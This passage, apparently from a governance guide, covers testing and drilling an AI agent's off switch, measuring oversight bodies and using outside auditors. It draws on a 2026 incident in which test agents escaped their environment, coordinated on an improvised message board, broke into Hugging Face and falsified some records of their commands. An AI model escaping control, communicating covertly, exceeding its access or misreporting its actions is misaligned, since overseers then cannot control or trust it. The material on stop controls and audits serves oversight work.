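| Evidence | The bank's records show that no payment left after the supervisor used the switch on 14 May | Whether it would work on another day, with someone else on duty |

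Records cannot replace a working off switch. Somebody could tick "off switch checked" in a log every Friday without testing the switch. Rosenbacke and colleagues would accept a claim of stop authority only if someone has used the stop or tested it under independent observation. Otherwise, they would prefer an honest statement that neither has happened.

### How often to test

An off switch can fail without anyone noticing because nobody uses it in normal operation. A renamed account or a deputy's expired password can disable the switch while the agent keeps paying invoices as usual. Chemical plants have the same problem with emergency valves that may not move for years. Their operators carry out proof tests, in which they work the valve at fixed intervals to find and repair hidden faults.

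A simple formula shows how much the interval matters. Suppose a switch develops hidden faults at a rate of *λ* a year, and staff test it every *T* years. Just after a test, the switch works. The chance that it has failed then rises steadily, reaching about *λT* just before the next test. An emergency could come at any time in between, so the average chance that the switch fails when somebody needs it is about half the peak:

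average chance of failure ≈ *λT* ÷ 2.

If the switch fails once in ten years on average, *λ* is 0.1. Yearly tests then give an average chance of failure of 5%, and quarterly tests give 1.25%. To get down to 1%, the firm would have to test about every ten weeks.

The formula works if faults are rare and random, the test finds all of them, and staff repair them at once. Software faults are often not random, because they usually appear when somebody changes something, so the firm should test the switch after any change that could affect it, as well as on fixed dates.

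A firm with a new switch also doesn't know the switch's failure rate, but it can get a rough figure from its own tests. If it tests ten similar switches every quarter and finds three faults in a year, the rate is about 0.3 faults a year per switch. The average chance that a switch won't work when needed is then nearly 4%, even with quarterly tests.

Incomplete tests are a more serious problem. Suppose the quarterly test uses a copy of the agent and finds only 80% of possible faults. The other 20% stay hidden until a full test on the live system every four years. At 0.1 failures a year, the faults that the quarterly test can find add 1 percentage point to the average chance of failure, and the rest add 4. The total is 5%, the same as with one complete test a year.

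A test can also leave the switch disabled, for instance if an engineer disconnects it to avoid disturbing the suppliers and forgets to reconnect it. A second person should check the connection before the test ends.

### Two switches with one weakness

As a backup, the firm can telephone the bank and have it refuse the firm's electronic instructions. If the main switch and the backup each have a 5% chance of failing, and the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is roughly 0.25%. This rises to about 0.33% if staff test both on the same day, because both are then most likely to be broken shortly before the next test.

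Now suppose that one failure in ten disables both switches. These shared failures alone give a 0.5% chance of losing both, which is more than the chance of two separate failures coinciding. A third switch with the same weakness would hardly help, because the 0.5% would remain.

Reviewers who look for shared credentials and networks may still overlook the telephones. If the phones use the office network and it goes down, the supervisor can't revoke the agent's credential or call the bank. With a mobile phone and a printed copy of the bank's number, the supervisor could still call.

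These calculations cover accidents but not a thief or an agent that looks for weaknesses and tries one control after another. OpenAI concludes in its technical report on the July 2026 incident that organisations need overlapping, independent controls and should expect models to attack those controls.

### Running a drill

A proof test shows whether the switch works, while a drill also shows whether people can use it and recover afterwards. Experiments on whether models resist shutdown do not show whether people can do this, because they leave out the organisation around the model.

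At the payment firm, the outside member of the review body chooses the date and tells only the chair and the bank. She puts 30 duplicate payments in the queue for a dummy supplier whose account belongs to the firm, so no money can be lost. The chair can call off the drill, and a code word tells everyone if a real fault occurs. The drill might go like this:

| Step | What the observer checks | Result |
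|---|---|---|
| Unannounced start | How long the person on duty takes to notice | The supervisor is at lunch, and the deputy notices after six minutes |
| Stop | How long the decision and the stop take | Four minutes to decide and one to act, making 11 in all |
| Confirmation | Whether activity has ceased everywhere | The bank receives no more payments, but a scheduled task is still logging in with an old key |
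| Fallback | Whether clerks can pay ten urgent invoices by hand | One clerk's bank login has expired |
| Restart | Whether the agent resumes safely | It queues two of the ten invoices again because a clerk did not record them |
| Record | Whether each failure has an owner, a deadline and a repeat test | Four failures, all due for repair within ten working days |

The stop came within the 20-minute time budget, but it took three minutes longer than the slowest case the reviewers had assumed, so they should now use 11 minutes in their calculations. The old key is the most worrying result, because the payments had stopped and most people would have ended the drill there. To confirm that everything has stopped, the observer has to check every account, queue, scheduled task and running copy in the agent's register entry, using records the agent cannot change.

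Later drills should be harder. The observer can disconnect the office network, start the drill when the deputy is alone, or require the backup switch. Using the backup also blocks wages and manual payments, so the firm might test it once a year on a quiet day agreed with the bank. If several drills in a row reveal no problems, they are probably too easy.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

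OpenAI's report also contains measured times from a real emergency. The company was running tests of its models' hacking abilities when agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Staff had several earlier chances to act:

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
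| 27 June | An alert led responders to one of the hacking tests and a message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that an internal service was compromised, took it offline and began repairs |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which detected them and cut off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
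| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI made the connection about eight weeks after the first sighting and a week after Hugging Face cut off the agents. The alert on 19 July came from later activity against OpenAI's own systems, so the company might have taken longer to find the source if the agents had stopped after attacking Hugging Face. Responders then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response.

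Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The staff on call in June had a harder decision than the table suggests, since a hacking test is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking. But they could have stopped the test and decided not to, so a better switch would not have helped.

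According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. They let the tests resume after repairing the faults they knew about. The payment firm can reduce this risk by keeping every report of odd behaviour in one log, giving each report an owner, and requiring reviewers to read the open reports before any restart.

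The stop was slow and incomplete. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. Meanwhile, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. By 23 July staff had reported that everything using that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running. The confirmation step in a drill should catch this kind of mistake.

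OpenAI has since changed its rules and now expects staff to pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. In August, it was still developing a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds, and tools to halt tests across the company, so the report has no drill results for them.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion. This is encouraging, but a past incident is easier to detect than a new one, and OpenAI had used hindsight to improve its search for this kind of behaviour. An earlier alert would also have achieved little if staff had again decided to let the test run.

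Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's staff used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. The safeguards on commercial models had blocked this work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so staff used a model that they could run on their own machines. A drill should therefore include the tools for investigating an incident. The company also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

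Other companies can learn from such an incident by searching their own records. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic examined about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

### Measuring the review

Even with a working switch, the review body may be slow, easily ignored or unaware of half the systems in use. A few figures can reveal this, but people will start to manipulate them once their jobs or budgets depend on the results:

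| Measure | What it can reveal | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed after a challenge | Whether objections have any effect | Accept trivial objections, or submit a bad plan in order to improve it |
| Time to decide | Whether the body delays work or rushes it | Return submissions as "incomplete" to restart the clock, or approve them unread |
| Systems found outside the inventory | How much escapes review | Stop looking |
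| Conditions met late | Whether systems run before their safeguards are ready | Set easy conditions, or extend deadlines just before they pass |
| Stops used | Whether people use their authority | Count routine shutdowns as stops, or press staff to fix faults without stopping |
| False alarms | Whether the triggers suit the system | Relabel false alarms as maintenance, or blame staff until they stop raising them |
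| Time from first report to full assessment | Whether anyone follows up warnings | Enter a report in the log only after assessing it |

The last measure comes from the OpenAI incident, and Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that organisations should record such delays.

It makes no sense to set a target for the number of stops. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that frequent stops may mean that supervisors are alert or that earlier controls are weak. False alarms are also hard to interpret. The payment supervisor should stop the agent when the chance of a serious fault exceeds 5%, so some false alarms are to be expected, and a year without any may mean that the supervisor waits too long.

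The number of unlisted systems found depends on how hard people look, but comparing two separate searches can give an estimate of how many both missed. Suppose a search of credentials finds 40 agents, a search of software bills finds 30, and 24 appear in both. The credential search found 24 of the 30 agents on the bills, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all agents, there are about 50. The two searches found 46 between them, so about four are still missing. The true number is probably higher, because an agent set up informally may not appear in either the credentials or the bills.

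The body should look closely at overdue conditions when the department asks for more permissions. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term "review debt" for unresolved findings that an organisation carries into the next stage. If the payment firm still has not fixed two failures from its last drill, the body should not raise the agent's limits.

To make manipulation harder, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that an independent supervisor keep the original logs and times, check a sample of decisions and publish any change in the counting rules. The payment firm can give this work to its internal auditor. With only a dozen decisions a year, each one changes a percentage by about eight points, so the board would learn more from reading three or four complete cases than from following the percentages.

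### Outside checks

People inside the firm may share the same blind spots or be unwilling to report a colleague's mistake. Outsiders can help if they have access to the right things:

| Outsider | What they check | Access they need |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator embedded at an AI developer | How models behave and whether safeguards work, before and after release | The models, full records of their actions, the staff and the test systems, on a continuing basis |
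| Registered auditor | Whether the organisation's controls worked over the past year | The inventory, permissions, decision records and original drill times, with freedom to choose the sample and watch a drill |
| Investigator after an incident | What happened and why | Evidence from the whole period, and freedom to follow it and publish |

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators. A public body approves registered auditors and can remove them from its register, as with the firms that audit listed companies. The payment firm's auditor would need the bank's records to check the firm's account of each stop, but would not need to examine the language model in detail.

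The investigation of OpenAI's incident shows how much the terms of access matter. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe their six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records of agents' work. After they pointed out gaps, it provided a fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300.

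The investigators could not run the main model involved. The agreed scope began on 26 June and excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs, so the investigators could not examine the missed warning in May or judge whether OpenAI had responded properly. Those are the two matters a review body would most want examined. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

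The evidence was also hard to trust. In about 7% of the records, agents had falsified some of the commands they appeared to have run. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, but they show why a firm needs records from outside the system. The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They acknowledge that it made mistakes and that they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

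Before METR agreed to this narrower investigation, it had set out what a full one would require. Outsiders should be able to run every model involved, see complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have access and editorial independence like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. The commenter thought the law should require this after serious incidents if companies refused.

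### Who pays the outsiders

Critics argue that outsiders who depend on a firm for their income cannot be independent of it. For example, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a company can stop paying embedded evaluators when it dislikes their conclusions. Even without such a threat, an auditor who hopes to win next year's contract has a reason to describe a failure gently.

Investigators who charge no fee still depend on the company for access, and may soften their wording to keep it. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they needed OpenAI's cooperation and used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They say that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about the report, though they stand by its conclusions.

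One response is to have companies pay for inspections without choosing the inspector, as they would under the pooled fund for AI laboratories. Rosenbacke and colleagues also describe a proposal under which companies buy oversight from private supervisors that governments license and supervise. A supervisor that was too lenient could lose its licence. Supervision paid for by an industry has worked in the past. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks ran a clearing house that inspected its members and could suspend or expel them.

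Another reply is that a paid outsider is still useful when the findings are easy to check. If an auditor reports that the stop took 11 minutes and an old key still worked, the board can check this against the bank's records and the access logs. An opinion that the firm has a "strong safety culture" is hard to verify. The objection is much stronger when the outsider has to judge whether a new model is safe enough to release, because there may be no independent record that would expose a lenient answer.

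The payment firm can afford an auditor but not a pooled fund. Its board, not the finance department, should appoint the auditor for a single three-year term at a fixed fee. The auditor chooses the cases and the date of one drill each year, and sends the findings to the board before managers can edit them. The firm could also exchange reviewers with another company that runs similar agents. The companies would have to protect each other's confidential information and might go easy on each other if they were friendly, but neither reviewer's salary would depend on the firm under review.
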